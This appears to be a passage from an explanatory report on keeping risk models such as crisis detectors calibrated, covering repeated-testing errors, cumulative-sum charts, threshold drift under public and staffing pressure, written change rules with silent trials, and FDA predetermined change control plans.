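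Repeated testing also produces false signals when each test includes all the data so far. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) reports a simulation in which testing a sound model ten times at the usual 5 percent level produced at least one false signal in 21 percent of runs. Using a 0.5 percent level for each test reduced this to 3 percent. The owner therefore has to decide the number of tests in advance. A stricter level also makes real changes harder to detect.

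### Cumulative-sum monitoring

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed for continuous monitoring. Like the sequential test described earlier, it adds up evidence from one period to the next, but it never concludes that all is well and stops. Franck and colleagues use this rule:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + W)

W is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the latest outcomes if the model had lost calibration in a specified way, divided by their probability if it had not. Evidence of lost calibration raises the running total of W, and evidence against it lowers the total, but never below zero. The chart signals when the total passes a limit.

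For the model that expects 10 emergencies a month, a chart designed to detect a 50 percent rise has approximately:

W = 0.405 × emergencies found − 5

A month with 14 emergencies adds about 0.7 to the total, and a normal month with 10 subtracts about 0.9, so the effect of one bad month soon disappears. Four months in a row with 15, none remarkable on its own, bring the total to 4.3. Such a run is about 76 times as likely if emergencies have become 50 percent more common as if nothing has changed.

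The limit is also a threshold that trades false signals against slow detection. Franck and colleagues set it by simulation so that a calibrated model has the same chance of a false signal at every step, which was 0.5 percent in their tests. With one case per step, a calibrated model ran for an average of 234 steps before a false signal, while the chart detected a doubling of the odds after 37.

Those simulations used probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, which makes each outcome informative. A case with a 0.15 percent risk provides only about one-seventieth as much evidence of a doubling. A chart with a similar limit would need roughly 2,500 such cases instead of 37.

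*KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for auditing clinical risk models, compared three limits in 48 runs and recommended none as a default. The strictest eliminated false signals in one group of patients but left a degraded model in use for longer. The right limit depends on the harm from that delay and the work a false signal creates, so the owner should set it in advance, using data from the local population.

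A signal shows that the probabilities no longer match the outcomes, but not why. Franck and colleagues suggest recalibrating on recent data, but they think it is usually better to check first whether someone updated the model, conditions changed or new kinds of cases appeared. In their image example, the new cases were birds and planes that the network had never seen. New slang for suicide could affect a crisis detector in the same way, and the owner would have to retrain it to recognise the slang.

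### How a threshold ratchets down or up

Most pressure to change a threshold comes from individual events. Suppose a crisis service has four publicised misses a year, and managers respond to each by cutting the threshold by 10 percent. After three years, the threshold is at 28 percent of its original value, even if the detector's accuracy never changed. If managers instead raise the threshold by 10 percent each time responders are overwhelmed, also four times a year, it more than triples over the same period.

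| | Threshold if cut after misses | False alarms accepted per emergency | Threshold if raised after overload | False alarms accepted per emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.9% | 16 | 5.9% | 16 |
| After 1 year | 3.9% | 25 | 8.6% | 11 |
| After 2 years | 2.5% | 38 | 12.6% | 7 |
| After 3 years | 1.7% | 59 | 18.5% | 4 |

Seemingly small adjustments, each made for a sympathetic reason, can move a threshold until it implies that one emergency is worth 59 false alarms, or only 4, without anyone having chosen that ratio. These numbers are hypothetical, but any rule that moves a threshold in only one direction has this problem. A threshold lowered after a publicised miss isn't raised again after a month without one, and a threshold raised to relieve responders isn't lowered after a quiet week.

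The pressure to keep lowering the threshold continues even when lowering it reduces misses. If a detector misses 100 of 500 emergencies a year and a lower threshold reduces that to 75, the remaining misses are still more than enough to produce four news stories. An owner who set a threshold of 5.9 percent also accepted that some people with a 5 percent risk would turn out to be in danger, so one such case is a tragedy but not evidence that the threshold was wrong.

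Repeated increases in the threshold are harder to notice from outside, because people whose emergencies are missed may never appear in the records. They can also hide a staff shortage, so the threshold's owner should record any increase caused by overload as a temporary capacity limit and set a date for reversing it.

If bad publicity and staff complaints both push on the threshold at the same time, they can cancel out, and the threshold will look stable. It will still depend on the balance between those pressures rather than on the harm caused by missed emergencies and false alarms.

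A miss should instead prompt an investigation of that case and be counted in the next scheduled estimate. With the shrinkage formula above, finding 11 emergencies where the model expected 10 raises the estimated odds by about 3 percent, and finding 9 lowers them by the same amount, so random variation tends to average out. If the investigation finds a fault, such as a broken link between accounts, the owner should repair it without changing the threshold.

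### A written change rule

An owner can resist both ratchets by writing down, before the next crisis, what would justify a change. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Reason | State whether the harms, the risk at each score or the detector's accuracy has changed |
| Minimum evidence | 50 confirmed emergencies from randomly chosen reviews, all under the same definition |
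| Maximum step | Change the estimated odds by no more than 25 percent a quarter, and 50 percent before a full review |
| Silent trial | Run the new version beside the old one for a month without acting on its alarms |
| Rollback | Keep the old version ready, and return to it if alarms exceed a stated number |
| Approval | Someone who manages neither the responders nor the company's public image |

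*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* repeats the advice that researchers should measure a model's performance on new data before they update it. Before adjusting for a change in how much harm an error does, the owner needs a reason to think the harm has changed, such as longer waiting times. Reviewed cases cannot supply that reason, however many there are.

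A maximum step limits the damage from a mistaken update but delays a justified one. If the odds of an emergency doubled, three steps of 25 percent would correct most of the error, but they would take three quarters. They would also exceed the 50 percent limit along the way and trigger a full review, which is appropriate for so large a change. Repairs to known faults should not wait for the next quarter.

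A silent trial takes little of reviewers' time because they need to check only the cases on which the two versions disagree. Suppose the old version flags 1,000 cases and the new one flags 1,150, with 950 in common. Reviewers find 6 emergencies among the 200 cases that only the new version flags, and 2 among the 50 that only the old version flags. The new version therefore catches 4 more emergencies and raises 146 more false alarms, or about 37 for each extra emergency. That is too many for an owner who accepts at most 16 false alarms per extra emergency, but worthwhile for one who accepts up to 100.

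The 250 reviews would take about 21 hours. With so few emergencies the result is uncertain, so the owner may need to extend the trial. Even in a silent trial, a reviewer who finds a live emergency should respond to it at once, so the reviews have to happen quickly.

The record of each change should list the probability threshold separately from the calibration, which converts scores into probabilities, and different people should approve each. Statisticians can judge whether new data justify recalibrating. Changing the threshold means deciding how much harm to accept, so it needs approval from people with the authority to make that decision and, if possible, from representatives of those who bear the harm.

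The FDA already uses a similar system for medical devices that contain AI. In December 2022, Congress gave it the authority to approve predetermined change control plans, and the agency published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. A plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop, test and release them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

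A plan for a hospital's crisis detector could allow quarterly intercept updates within a stated limit, require a silent trial before any refit, and exclude changes to the probability threshold. The manufacturer could then correct the estimates quickly as patients change, but it would have to return to the regulator to change how many false alarms are accepted for each emergency. A chatbot company that adopted such a plan voluntarily would need an outside body to fill the regulator's role, because a company that can approve its own exceptions is still exposed to both ratchets.
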